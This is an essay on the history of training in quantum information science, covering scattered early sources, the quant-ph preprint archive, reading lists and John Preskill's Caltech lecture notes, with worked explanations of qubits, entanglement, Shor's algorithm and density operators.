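# How lecture notes, a textbook, an archive and summer schools created common training in quantum information

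## Why newcomers to quantum information had no common starting point in the mid-1990s

Quantum information is the study of storing, sending and processing information in quantum systems, such as single atoms or photons. It includes quantum computing, communication and cryptography. In *Quantum Information Science* (2013), the physicist Carlton Caves traces its beginnings to the 1960s and 1970s, when some physicists were testing the foundations of quantum mechanics and a group of opticians, electrical engineers and mathematical physicists worked out what measurements can reveal. Computing became part of the field in the 1980s. In 1981, at a conference outside Boston, Richard Feynman told roughly fifty physicists and computer scientists that a computer built on quantum mechanics might handle the mathematics of quantum physics better than an ordinary one. *The Birth of Quantum Computing* (2021)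 dates quantum computing from that meeting.

Few people paid attention to quantum information until 1994, when Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a fast way to factor whole numbers on a quantum computer, though nobody had built one. Physicists, computer scientists, mathematicians and engineers then entered the field at about the same time. They had no standard course and no book written for all of them. The lecture notes and the textbook that later newcomers started from were still some years away, so a student in 1995 or 1996 had to learn the subject from separate sources.

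### Qubits, measurement, entanglement and circuits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states, which physicists write |0⟩ and |1⟩ (the bracket, or "ket", is only a label for a quantum state). For a single photon, |0⟩ can stand for horizontal polarization and |1⟩ for vertical. The photon can also be in a superposition, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A photon polarized at 45 degrees is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.

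Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it leaves the qubit in whichever state came up, so the original α and β are gone. For the 45-degree photon the odds are even. Turn the measuring filter by 45 degrees, though, and the same photon gives the same answer every time. Information in a quantum state therefore depends on how one reads it, a point that the computer scientist André Berthiaume makes with this very example. Berthiaume, in *Quantum Computation*, also has a good device for showing that superposition is more than ignorance about a hidden bit. A tank of sugar water slowly rotates the polarization of light passing through it, and with the right length and concentration it rotates by 45 degrees:

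|0⟩ becomes (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and |1⟩ becomes (−|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.

If a photon enters one tank as |0⟩ and is then measured, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it passes through two tanks in a row, it always comes out as |1⟩, whereas a bit merely randomized by the first tank would still be random after the second. The two contributions to |0⟩ are +1/2 and −1/2, so they cancel. This is interference, and quantum algorithms work largely by making the unwanted answers cancel.

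Entanglement needs at least two qubits. In their encyclopaedia article *Quantum Information Processing, Science of* (2000), Emanuel Knill and Michael Nielsen call a joint state entangled if it cannot be factored into a state for each system. The usual example is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. If it were a product of a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, the coefficient of |01⟩, ad, would have to be zero, so a or d would be zero. But then ac or bd, the coefficients of |00⟩ and |11⟩, would also be zero, and the state contains both terms. Measuring the two qubits gives 00 or 11, each with probability 1/2.

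Two coins secretly set to match would also agree every time. But entangled photons still agree every time when both filters are turned by 45 degrees, whereas photons that left the source as plain |00⟩ or |11⟩ pairs would agree only half the time. This result alone leaves open the possibility that each photon carries a prepared answer for every setting. If no influence travels faster than light, such prepared answers must satisfy Bell inequalities, which compare the results across several settings. Quantum mechanics predicts that entangled photons violate these inequalities, and experiments in the early 1980s supported that prediction.

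A quantum circuit applies simple operations, called gates, to qubits in a fixed order before they are measured. Each gate acts on one or two qubits, and the number of gates is a measure of the work required. The controlled-NOT gate flips the second qubit if the first is 1 and otherwise does nothing. If two photons start in |00⟩, passing the first through the sugar water gives (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. A controlled-NOT then produces the entangled pair, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, so the circuit has two gates.

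### Two results that drew people in

Most people can multiply 127 by 229 on paper in under a minute, but recovering those factors from their product, 29,083, takes about an hour. The physicist Artur Ekert and the mathematician Richard Jozsa use this example in *Quantum computation and Shor's factoring algorithm* (1996) to introduce efficient algorithms, whose number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of digits. Nobody knew an efficient way to factor on an ordinary computer, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depended on there being none.

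Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a period. To factor 15, one picks a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divides successive powers of that number by 15. The remainders run 1, 7, 4, 13 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, whose neighbours, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. For a large number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can hold a superposition over many exponents at once, and a Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes cancel except near values from which the period can be calculated.

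Cryptographers had not expected an attack from quantum physics. Shor (1998) recalls that many theoretical computer scientists had more or less convinced themselves that no kind of computing machine could offer such a large speed-up over a digital one.

Rolf Landauer of IBM raised the obvious objection, noise, within weeks at a conference in Santa Fe. According to Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, a computation of N steps without some protection against faults needs each step to be accurate to one part in N, and factoring a number of cryptographic interest takes roughly a billion steps. Ordinary computers deal with faults by keeping copies and comparing them, but quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown state, and looking at the qubits to check them destroys the superposition.

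Quantum error correction got around this problem. In 1995 Shor published a code that spreads one qubit over nine, and by 1996 Robert Calderbank and Shor, and independently Andrew Steane, had a general method for building such codes. Extra qubits record which error occurred but no information about the protected state, so correcting the error does not damage that state. Further work showed that a quantum computer can run indefinitely if its error rate is below a certain threshold. Caves, who works in the field, makes the strong claim that error correction is perhaps the most surprising and important finding about quantum mechanics since the 1920s.

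Ekert and Jozsa wrote in 1996 that it was not clear whether anyone could build a quantum computer, and they estimated that a design using quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold a single electron) might manage about ten steps. People joined the field anyway, because its results were theorems they could check and extend with pencil and paper, and because those results had implications for ciphers already in use. Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller's proposal to compute with trapped ions also gave laboratories that could already control single atoms something definite to try. A workshop series in Turin that began with a handful of people outgrew the villa where it was held.

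### What each group was missing

Most computer scientists knew no quantum mechanics. Shor, the best-documented case, was an exception. He had taken several physics courses at Caltech before moving into mathematics, and he thinks this is why he followed a 1992 talk on quantum Turing machines better than other computer scientists did. Yet some years before that talk, he had heard Charles Bennett describe BB84, a scheme for sharing secret keys using photons, and had tried and failed to prove it secure. He gave up because he could not see how to turn quantum mechanics into mathematics fit for a rigorous proof, and a colleague without his physics background would have had little chance of doing so.

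Physicists had the opposite problem, because their training did not include complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory a computation needs grow with the size of its input. The Ekert and Jozsa review suggests what its physicist readers needed, since it begins by explaining Turing machines and ends with an appendix on Euclid's algorithm. Their training also left out coding theory. The same review describes classical error correction as measuring the state of the computation and resetting the copies to the majority answer, and so concludes that the method cannot carry over directly to quantum computation. Anyone who had worked with codes would have known that a parity check can show whether two bits agree without revealing the value of either. Quantum error correction depends on this kind of partial information.

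Shor had not studied coding theory at school. He learned it from colleagues in the mathematics centre at Bell Labs. Later, while studying a five-qubit code, he asked his colleague Neil Sloane how to find its symmetry group. Sloane pointed him to some software with a sample program, which happened to compute a group of the same size, 5,160,960. The two groups turned out to be the same, and this coincidence led to the theory of stabilizer codes, which Daniel Gottesman discovered at the same time. Most newcomers had no colleague like Sloane nearby to ask.

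A physics degree did not teach all the quantum mechanics that newcomers needed. Caves points out that the opticians, engineers and mathematical physicists of the 1960s and 1970s had gone well beyond the account of measurement that quantum mechanics courses gave, and often still give. In the usual course, a measurement sorts a system into mutually exclusive states, so a qubit has two possible results. In a general measurement, the qubit interacts with a second system and the two are then measured together, which can give three or four possible results. An eavesdropper on a quantum channel can make such measurements, which is one reason BB84 was hard to prove secure.

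The wider theory also covered open systems, which interact with their surroundings. A qubit entangled with its surroundings has no ket of its own, so describing it requires a density operator, a matrix used in place of the ket. Much of the noise in a quantum computer comes from this kind of entanglement. A physicist could therefore have solved the hydrogen atom and still lack the tools for communication and error correction, the two subjects where the field was moving fastest.

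The National Science Foundation's *Quantum Information Science*, the report of an October 1999 workshop, describes the same situation in universities. Courses emphasized the applications of quantum mechanics over its foundations. Early researchers had needed to know many parts of physics, computer science, engineering and mathematics well, and students who wanted to follow them could not tell which department to join. Leaders of the field wrote the report partly to ask for money, so it may emphasize the difficulties. But they were describing 1999, when conditions had already improved since the mid-1990s.

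### What there was to read before 1997

The best book was Asher Peres's *Quantum Theory: Concepts and Methods*, from 1993. Peres wrote about the foundations: what it means to prepare and test a quantum system, Bell's theorem, general measurements, and the links between information and thermodynamics. He left out atomic structure and the other standard applications. *Asher Peres*, an obituary in Physics Today, calls the book arguably the modern successor to John von Neumann's classic treatise.

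In 1994 Nielsen, who later co-wrote the field's main textbook, was an undergraduate writing a thesis on Bell's inequality. He could find little clear writing on the subject apart from Bell's own paper and a few by David Mermin. Then his library received Peres's book, which Nielsen (2005), in *Asher Peres*, remembers as a revelation that explained thirty years of results simply. He recommends it to anyone who has taken a basic course in quantum physics, but most computer scientists had not taken one. The book also appeared a year before Shor's factoring algorithm, so newcomers drawn by Shor's work would find neither his algorithm nor his codes in it. Reviewers also complained that it was too expensive for graduate students.

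Ekert and Jozsa's review came out in July 1996. In 21 pages, they took physicists from the Turing machine through efficient algorithms, the Fourier transform and number theory to a full account of factoring, and then discussed cavities, quantum dots and ion traps. They used kets, Hilbert spaces and density operators without introducing them, which was reasonable in a physics journal but made the review very hard to follow for readers without that background. On error correction, they could only report that it was the subject of much current study.

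Berthiaume's article of the same year, in *Complexity Theory Retrospective II*, took nearly the opposite approach. It assumed that readers knew about Turing machines and built up quantum mechanics from the two-slit experiment as a list of numbered principles, with vectors and matrices and hardly any physics. A computer scientist could follow it from the first page, but a physicist would already have known much of the first half and would probably have wanted more help with the computing than a paragraph on Church's thesis. The article covered only ordinary measurements, which have mutually exclusive outcomes, and left out general measurements.

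The research papers were scattered across journals and conference proceedings. Bennett and Brassard had published BB84 in the proceedings of a 1984 conference on computers, systems and signal processing in Bangalore. David Deutsch's 1985 paper on the quantum computer appeared in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*, the teleportation paper in *Physical Review Letters*, and Peter Shor's factoring algorithm in the proceedings of a computer science symposium. Few people would have come across all four in their normal reading. Shor sent copies of his paper on request, some before he had finished it, and was still answering questions about mistakes in the early drafts long after he had fixed them. Alexei Kitaev, in Russia, heard about the result but could not get the paper, and worked out a different proof.

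The scattering of results across separate papers had some benefit, since Kitaev's proof became an important algorithm in its own right, but it probably only hindered people less gifted than he was. Even specialists missed earlier work. Peres had published the three-qubit code for bit errors in 1985, but Shor learned of this only after writing his own paper on error correction. In 1998, *An Introduction to Quantum Computers* still sent its readers to the original papers, one each for factoring, error correction and fault tolerance.

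### Notation, topics and texts

Quantum information lacked standardized training in the mid-1990s. That term can mean at least three things, which a field may develop at different times.

A shared notation was partly in place by 1996, since the introductions by Ekert and Jozsa and by Berthiaume both wrote kets and used the word "qubit". But what people now call circuits were "quantum networks" to Ekert and Jozsa and "quantum gate arrays" to Berthiaume. Both introductions also used the letter A for a one-qubit operation that turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition, but the two operations differ in the position of a minus sign, which could confuse a student reading both. Applying Ekert and Jozsa's operation twice returns the qubit to its original state, while applying Berthiaume's twice turns |0⟩ into |1⟩.

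Another is a shared set of topics, so that people can assume a colleague has learned about density operators, polynomial time and the nine-qubit code, for example, regardless of teacher or notation. The field was much further from having this. Both introductions built up to Shor's algorithm, but they took different routes, so their readers learned different things.

A shared text gives newcomers a common starting point when most of them have read the same book or notes. In 1996, a physicist and a complexity theorist who had each read the best introduction available to them might not have read any of the same pages.

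A single popular text tends to spread its notation, and probably its list of topics. Shared topics do not imply a shared text, however, because a dozen different books can teach the same ones. To test whether notation has settled, one can check whether papers from different groups need translating. To test whether topics have settled, one can compare syllabuses. Citations and reading lists show which texts people use, or at least say they use. They are the easiest evidence to count, but they are weak evidence of what anybody learned.

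## Collecting the papers in one archive, quant-ph

In the summer of 1994, physicists had no obvious place to post a paper on quantum computing online. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran free archives for preprints, which are papers made public before, or without, peer review. None of the archives was for quantum physics. In July, David DiVincenzo sent the condensed matter archive his proof that gates acting on two qubits at a time are enough for any quantum computation. In December, Karl Svozil sent a paper on quantum computation and complexity theory to hep-th, the archive for formal particle theory. By then, papers that fitted no other archive were going to hep-th, and particle theorists were complaining about it.

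On 21 December 1994 Los Alamos announced a new archive, quant-ph, for theoretical, experimental and philosophical papers on quantum phenomena and their applications. It is now the quantum physics section of arXiv, the later name for the whole server. Its first monthly list, *Authors and titles for December 1994* (1994), has 21 entries. Authors submitted twelve of these to quant-ph itself, and the other nine were cross-listed from other archives. Judging by their titles, none of the twelve was about quantum computing. Their subjects included squeezed light, perturbation theory, and string theory and black holes. Asher Peres co-wrote two of the twelve, and Svozil's paper was among the cross-listings. So quant-ph began as a general archive for physicists, and people in quantum information then adopted it.

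### From author to reader

The physicist Paul Ginsparg had written the original software over a few afternoons in the summer of 1991, for a few hundred colleagues in particle theory. *@xxx.lanl.gov first steps toward electronic research communication* (Ginsparg 1994) explains how it worked. An author typed the paper in TeX, a typesetting program for mathematics that stores everything as plain text, and e-mailed the file to the archive with a title and an abstract. The software numbered and stored the paper without anyone at Los Alamos having to handle it, and e-mailed subscribers a daily list of new titles and abstracts. Anyone who wanted a full paper e-mailed back the word "get" and the number, or fetched the file over the Web, which was still new.

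An author could replace a paper with a corrected version but could not take it down. If the result was wrong, a note saying so stayed in its place. Ginsparg thought this would embarrass people more than a faulty printed copy that soon ended up in a drawer. In June 1995 the server began turning TeX files into printable pages automatically, which helped readers who did not use TeX. A year later authors could submit through the Web.

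The archive had no referees or other supervision. Ginsparg expected papers of the kind that a research journal might publish, but he worried that "crackpots" with perpetual-motion machines would flood it once computer networks spread beyond universities. He considered starting with a group of trusted users who could authorize others, perhaps only people with a doctorate or studying for one, but in 1994 this was just an idea. Twenty years later, according to Scientific American's *With 1 Million Papers, Preprint Site Is Changing the Way Science Is*, arXiv had about 130 volunteer moderators who glanced at submissions to see whether they were appropriate, and software that looked for text copied from other papers, but neither check tested whether a paper was right.

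### How quickly it grew

At first a student could have read every abstract in quant-ph. *Authors and titles for September 1995* (1995) has 31 entries, about one a day, and *Authors and titles for January 1998* has 91. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2001* gives 147 papers and 25 cross-listings for January, and 1,910 papers and 358 cross-listings for the whole year. In 2021 authors submitted 7,298 new papers to quant-ph, nearly four times as many as in 2001, bringing the total since the archive opened to 87,466. *Authors and titles for October 2024* (2024) has 1,304 entries, including cross-listings, which is more than half the number for all of 2001.

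These numbers overstate the growth of quantum information for two reasons. They rise when researchers who used to publish only in journals start posting preprints as well, even if nobody does more research. They also include papers on other subjects, because quant-ph covers all of quantum physics. The first entry for January 1998, for example, is a reply to a comment about the stability of a confined Bose gas.

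### Counting the word "qubit"

Searching for a word that few people outside the field use is a better way to find quantum information papers. In 2015 Ginsparg searched arXiv for "qubit" and described the results in an e-mail, which the blog Quantum Frontiers printed. *20 years of qubits* gives monthly counts of the word's uses and of the papers containing it. Ginsparg sorted the papers by primary subject area, the one section in which an author files a paper, apart from any cross-listings. He found 669,394 uses in 29,587 papers, or about 23 per paper.

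His graph starts in December 1994 because it includes a paper by Svozil from that month, but the word "qubit" appears only in a rewritten version that Svozil posted in 2004. The first real use on arXiv came on 23 March 1995, in a paper by Charles Bennett, DiVincenzo, Peter Shor and others, who credited the term to Benjamin Schumacher and to a paper by Schumacher and Richard Jozsa. The next paper in quant-ph, by David Deutsch, Jozsa and others, used "qubit" without crediting anyone. This may be imperfect evidence that the word was already ordinary, since Jozsa was one of the authors, but it became ordinary soon afterwards.

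Of the 29,587 papers, 22,096, or about 75%, had quant-ph as their primary area. The condensed matter sections together had roughly 5,600, or 19%. Computational complexity had 85, or about 0.3%, and all the computer science sections together had only about 400.

The papers that founded quantum information had been scattered, but 75% of the arXiv papers that mentioned qubits between 1995 and 2015 had quant-ph as their main category, and the share is higher with cross-listings included. This is good evidence that the field had a common venue.

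The count of 85 papers does not show that complexity theorists had stayed away, because Ginsparg counted where authors filed their papers, and a complexity theorist who wanted physicists to read a result had good reason to file it in quant-ph. Computer scientists also came late to arXiv, and their submissions began to climb steeply only around 2007. Before then, some of them may have published work on qubits in conference proceedings without posting it, so that it is missing from both the 85 and the 29,587. Ginsparg thought, though he did not say how he had checked, that arXiv had nearly all of the history of the word "qubit" apart from Schumacher's first two articles. He considered this enough to trace the word's spread like an epidemic, as the historian David Kaiser had done for Feynman diagrams.

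The count is much weaker evidence about training. A word is the easiest part of a common language to pick up, and an author could start writing "qubit" after reading a single abstract. The totals would look the same whether all the authors had taken one course or each had learned the subject from different papers. They support the view that the field came to share some vocabulary, but they do not show that its members could expect each other to know the same topics, or that they had read the same text.

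### What a newcomer could and could not get from it

Free access probably mattered most to people outside the main research groups. Before the archives, particle theorists circulated printed preprints by post, and the larger groups spent $15,000 to $20,000 a year on copying, postage and labour. A student not on the right mailing list usually waited six months to a year for the journal version. Ginsparg argued that the archives gave a beginning graduate student the same access to new results as an established researcher, and that they would be especially useful in new interdisciplinary fields without their own journals. Quantum information fits his description well, although he was writing before quant-ph opened and did not mention the field.

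Shor at first sent out his factoring paper on request. In August 1995, nine months after presenting the result at a symposium, he posted an expanded, 28-page version in quant-ph, and he replaced it with a slightly revised one the following January. Once the paper was posted, anyone with a network connection could get the current text without knowing Shor or writing to him. The nine-month delay shows that a free archive gives quick access to a paper only if the author posts it promptly.

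Authors also used quant-ph to make published work easier to get. The first entry in *Authors and titles for April 1996* (1996) is a paper by Christopher Fuchs and Carlton Caves on the mathematics of quantum communication, which had appeared in the journal *Open Systems & Information Dynamics* the year before. They explained that they were posting it because the journal was hard to get. The archive also included longer expositions. The list for September 1995 has a 43-page review of a family of symmetry groups used in quantum mechanics and optics.

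Some physicists could use the archives more easily than others. Ginsparg noticed that Web requests fell every weekend in early 1994 and concluded that many physicists could get online only at work. Access improved, and by 2000 the American Physical Society, which publishes the main American physics journals, was setting up a copy of the whole server with Brookhaven National Laboratory. APS News' *APS and BNL Host XXX e-Print Archive Mirror* called the archive an essential resource for physics research.

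The archive gave newcomers no guidance on what to read first. It lists papers in order of arrival, so a student looking for an introduction to error correction would have to find it among papers on other topics, and might miss it. A patient student could perhaps have coped when there was one new paper a day, but *Showing new listings for Wednesday, 26 November 2025* (2025) lists 46 new papers for a single day, not counting cross-listings.

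The lack of refereeing is also a bigger problem for beginners than for experts. Ginsparg defended it by saying that particle theorists had learned to judge from the title and abstract, and sometimes the authors' names, whether a paper was worth reading. He added that they checked the results for themselves. Someone a few weeks into the subject can't do either. Research papers also don't usually include exercises, so a reader who has misunderstood one may not find out for months.

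### Lists, reviews and a very long bibliography

People were making reading lists for beginners before quant-ph existed. In September 1994, Shapter sent *More quantum references* (1994) to an e-mail list. It listed references, mostly on quantum cryptography, for readers who were "just getting started". These were simply the articles the compiler had in his files, from sources including cryptography conferences, the *Journal of Cryptology* and a computer science newsletter.

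Once the papers were online, reading lists could link to them. *Extended references on quantum computing*, on the website of California State University, Stanislaus, gave quant-ph addresses for some of its entries, so readers could find those papers without going to a library. But the entries were in alphabetical order, which didn't show beginners what to read first. The second was a paper by Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd on what computers could do if quantum mechanics were nonlinear, a question beginners could leave until much later.

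Pieter Kok's list, which he kept for Rinton Press' *Quantum Information and Computation Web-corner*, was more selective. In August 2001 it had only six entries for lecture notes and tutorials. The first was John Preskill's notes, which he had released on a Caltech course page rather than through quant-ph. The others included Umesh Vazirani's Berkeley course, a tutorial by Samuel Braunstein, a mini-course by André Berthiaume, and Oded Goldreich's notes on ordinary cryptography and complexity theory. Goldreich's notes were a sensible choice for physicists, whose degrees had taught them neither subject. Kok also listed research groups and about two dozen conferences, so a student with no contacts could find out where researchers met. He mostly described what was on each page in a line or two, and he didn't say which notes suited which reader or what to read after them.

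Kok linked to Quick Reviews for Quantum Computation and Information, a site maintained by Daniel Gottesman, who had helped to found the theory of stabilizer codes. The name suggests short reviews of papers. If so, the site helped readers choose papers more directly than a list of links could, because a reviewer can warn them that a paper is unreliable or that an easier account exists. Kok's single-line mention is not evidence that many students used the site.

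Adán Cabello, a physicist in Seville, aimed for broad coverage in *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information* (Cabello, 2019), which sorts references by subject in about 30 pages and then lists them alphabetically in more than 400. Most of the guide predates 2019, and its entries on the Bell–Kochen–Specker theorem, one of the main theorems about hidden variables, stop in 2004. The headings alone would have shown a newcomer what the parts of the subject were, which no monthly list in quant-ph would have done. Under quantum computation, for instance, Cabello separates algorithms, logic gates, error correction and experiments, and he divides the algorithms further into factoring, searching, simulation and so on.

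Some entries have comments, and the best of these guide the reader. Cabello recommends one article as extremely useful for understanding Niels Bohr's reply to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, and describes another as an easy introduction, featuring Sherlock Holmes, to their argument and Bell's. Most entries, however, give only names and years, in roughly chronological order within each subject, so the guide is better suited to readers who already know which question they are asking. Cabello compiled it mainly for himself, and he warned readers that it was incomplete and reflected his own "preferences, tastes and phobias".

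Exercises had to come from people who were teaching. In 2001, a student could find them through Kok's list only by following its links to Preskill's and Vazirani's courses, which both had homework problems online.

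## Writing and releasing lecture notes: Preskill's course at Caltech

The lecture notes at the top of Pieter Kok's 2001 list came from a course that John Preskill, a theoretical physicist at Caltech, first taught in 1997–98. Preskill was fairly new to the field. *John Preskill AIP Interview 2021*, which David Zierler (2021) conducted for the American Institute of Physics, records his account of how he entered it. He had worked on particle physics and black holes. In the mid-1980s he read a paper by David Deutsch on quantum computing and wrongly concluded that a quantum computer could do little more than an ordinary computer that uses random numbers. In 1993 the United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the accelerator that particle theorists of his generation were waiting for. The following year, about a month after Shor found his factoring algorithm, Artur Ekert mentioned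 it in a talk at Caltech, and Preskill began to change fields.

Richard Feynman had already taught a Caltech course that touched on quantum computing. He gave it several times with Carver Mead and John Hopfield, and its main subject was what computing machines can and cannot do. When Preskill looked through Feynman's papers decades later, he found nothing in the lectures about quantum computers being more powerful than ordinary ones, although Feynman had made that point in his 1981 talk. Feynman had concentrated on whether computing must use up energy. Preskill therefore had little to build on, and the main results he wanted to teach were recent. Quantum factoring was three years old, error correction was two, and fault tolerance was one.

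Preskill writes in *Course Information for Physics 219/Computer Science 219 Quantum Computation* that the course ran for two terms in its first year. He repeated it the next year with Alexei Kitaev, who had worked out his own version of Shor's result while in Russia, and in 2000–01 it became a more complete three-term course. Preskill could bring Kitaev to Caltech as a visiting professor only because he had a grant from DARPA, the American military's research agency. Kitaev later based part of a textbook, *Classical and Quantum Computation*, on his lectures for the course.

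### Why he wrote the notes and put them online

Preskill had written long sets of notes before. In the early 1980s he wrote notes by hand for a course on quantum field theory, and photocopies circulated widely. In 1990 the physicist Kip Thorne encouraged him to teach a term on Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that black holes are predicted to emit, to students who knew general relativity but no quantum field theory. Preskill had ten weeks, so he taught only the field theory they needed. He began with the simplest kind of field, went on to the radiation that an accelerating observer sees in empty space, and used that to explain Hawking radiation. In 1997 he again had to teach people recent results without first teaching them the whole of a subject they hadn't studied.

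In his interview with Zierler, Preskill gives two reasons for the work he put into the quantum computing notes. The course was a chance to pull together new results, and he came to understand them properly by teaching them. He had the notes typed in LaTeX, a widely used version of TeX, and posted them online "in more or less real time" as he lectured. An advanced course might reach a few tens of students, he said, while notes on the Internet could reach thousands of readers. He was looking back 24 years, and describing what the Internet had made possible more than what he had planned. He did make a habit of posting course material, though, and his home page also offers his field theory notes and the pages of several other courses.

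### The chapters and their order

By the spring of 2026 the notes had nine chapters, numbered 1 to 7, 9 and 10, totaling 587 pages. The first six chapters, from 1997–98, had filled 321 pages as a single file. Preskill keeps older versions of most chapters on the course page, so readers can see how those chapters changed.

| Chapter | Older version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction and Overview | none listed | Fall 1997, 30 pages |
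| 2. Foundations I: States and Ensembles | 40 pages | July 2015, 52 pages |
| 3. Foundations II: Measurement and Evolution | 62 pages | July 2015, 66 pages |
| 4. Quantum Entanglement | 28 pages | 2001, 70 pages, incomplete |
| 5. Classical and Quantum Circuits | first half of the old Chapter 6 (91 pages) | July 2015, 54 pages |
| 6. Quantum Algorithms | rest of the old Chapter 6 | November 2020, 64 pages |
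| 7. Quantum Error Correction | 92 pages | March 2026, 86 pages |
| 8. Fault-tolerant quantum computation | none | not typeset |
| 9. Topological Quantum Computation | none listed | June 2004, 68 pages |
| 10. Quantum Shannon Theory | the old Chapter 5 (64 pages) | June 2025, 97 pages |

Chapter 1 surveys the whole subject. Chapters 2 and 3 cover open systems, the part of quantum mechanics that physics degrees tended to skip. They come early because nearly everything later depends on them. Readers need density operators, for instance, to follow the treatment of noise in Chapter 7 and the definitions of entropy in Chapter 10. Chapter 4 is about entanglement, and Chapters 5 and 6 cover circuits before algorithms because an algorithm's efficiency is measured by the number of gates it uses.

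Quantum Shannon theory, the subject of Chapter 10, extends Claude Shannon's theory of communication to quantum systems. It covers, for example, how far one can compress a stream of qubits and how much information a noisy channel can carry. Preskill originally put it fifth, before computing, and *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation* (Preskill, 2005) outlines a course taught in that order. Classes began on 28 September 2005, with six lectures on foundations, about five on entanglement and about eight on information theory. The course reached circuits in January and factoring in lecture 29, on 3 February. The outline ends in March after 37 lectures and has no block on error correction, which appears only in the opening overview.

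A computer scientist who enrolled to learn Shor's algorithm would have had to wait a long time for it. By 2008–09 Preskill had moved information theory to the end of the third term, according to the lecture-by-lecture schedule in *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation* (Preskill, 2008). In the course described in *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation* (Preskill, 2013), factoring came in lecture 16, on 20 November, and error correction opened the winter term. Moving information theory accounts for most of the difference. The chapter numbers changed later, so students learning information theory in May 2009 were still reading Chapter 5.

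### Half of an entangled pair

The density operator is the main tool of Chapter 2. It can describe systems that a ket can't, and half of an entangled pair is probably the best example.

Take first a single qubit that does have a ket, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Its density operator is a two-by-two matrix. The entries on the diagonal are |α|² and |β|², the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. The other two entries are αβ* and α*β, where the star means the complex conjugate, and they keep track of how the two amplitudes are related, which is what interference depends on. Physicists write the matrix as |ψ⟩⟨ψ|, a column of amplitudes multiplied by the matching row. The photon polarized at 45 degrees is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, or |+⟩ for short, and its density operator is

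|+⟩⟨+| = ½(|0⟩⟨0| + |0⟩⟨1| + |1⟩⟨0| + |1⟩⟨1|).

All four entries of the matrix are therefore 1/2.

Now take two photons in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Multiplying out in the same way gives the density operator of the pair:

½(|00⟩⟨00| + |00⟩⟨11| + |11⟩⟨00| + |11⟩⟨11|).

Suppose that the second photon has gone off somewhere and only the first can be measured. To get the first photon's density operator, split each term into a factor for each photon. The term |00⟩⟨11|, for instance, is |0⟩⟨1| for the first photon times |0⟩⟨1| for the second. If the second photon's two labels agree, keep the first photon's factor. If they differ, drop the term. (This is called taking the partial trace, and it amounts to adding up over everything that a measurement of the second photon might have found.) The two middle terms go, which leaves

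½(|0⟩⟨0| + |1⟩⟨1|) = I/2,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The two matrices have the same diagonal, so |+⟩ and the half-pair both give 0 and 1 with equal probability, and measurements in the 0/1 basis alone cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, one can turn the filter by 45 degrees and measure whether the photon is in |+⟩ or |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The probability of the result + is half the sum of the matrix's four entries. The entries sum to 2 for |+⟩, so the result is always +, and to 1 for I/2, so the result is + half the time. Ten photons from entangled pairs would all give + about once in a thousand tries, while ten photons in the state |+⟩ would do so every time.

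A coin toss can produce the same matrix. If someone prepares a photon as |0⟩ for heads and |1⟩ for tails and doesn't reveal the result, its density operator is I/2. It is also I/2 if the two states are |+⟩ and |−⟩. No measurement of the photon alone can distinguish these cases from each other or from half of an entangled pair. With an entangled pair, whoever holds the second photon can choose between the two coin tosses by measuring that photon in the 0/1 basis, which leaves the first in |0⟩ or |1⟩, or in the +/− basis, which leaves the first in |+⟩ or |−⟩. The first photon's density operator is I/2 either way, so the choice can't be used to send a message. Preskill's lectures cover the general case as the HJW theorem, named after Hughston, Jozsa and Wootters.

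The example also helps explain noise. Suppose a qubit in a quantum computer is in the state |+⟩ and a stray particle, starting in |0⟩, flips if the qubit is 1. This interaction is a controlled-NOT gate, and it leaves the two as the entangled pair above. The qubit's density operator changes from |+⟩⟨+| to I/2, though nobody has measured the qubit and its odds of being 0 or 1 are the same. The qubit has lost the ability to interfere, which is called decoherence. Preskill uses it to answer Schrödinger's puzzle about the cat that is half dead and half alive. Such a state is possible in principle, but it is so unstable that nobody sees it.

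In information theory, entropy measures the difference. A qubit in |+⟩ has an entropy of zero, because at least one measurement has a result that is certain. Half of a maximally entangled pair has an entropy of one bit, the most a qubit can have. Students who do this calculation in Chapter 2 are already using the central quantity of Chapter 10.

### Whom the course was for

Preskill wanted physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers to take the course together. His stated prerequisites are light for an advanced course. He writes that an earlier course in quantum mechanics would help but may not be essential. Some knowledge of classical information theory, coding theory and complexity theory would also help, though he promises to review these subjects when they come up. The part on codes needs a little group theory. He expected everyone to have gaps, much the same ones that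 had kept physicists and computer scientists from reading each other's introductions in 1996.

In the opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, Preskill warns students that the lectures will "adopt the perspective of a theoretical physicist" and asks them to tell him if he is assuming things they don't know. He begins the second chapter, *Foundations I*, by admitting that he has been talking about quantum theory without saying what it is, and then lays out the axioms. The first defines a state in terms of Hilbert spaces, which he also defines, as complex vector spaces with an inner product.

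This starting point requires no physics, so a computer scientist who is good at linear algebra could begin there. It is still abstract, and someone who had not used linear algebra for a few years would probably find it difficult. Students at Caltech could interrupt the lecturer or go to a teaching assistant, while a reader on the Web could only send an e-mail.

The 2008–09 course had nine problem sets, and Preskill put the solutions to all of them on the same page as the questions, which helped readers studying on their own to check their work.

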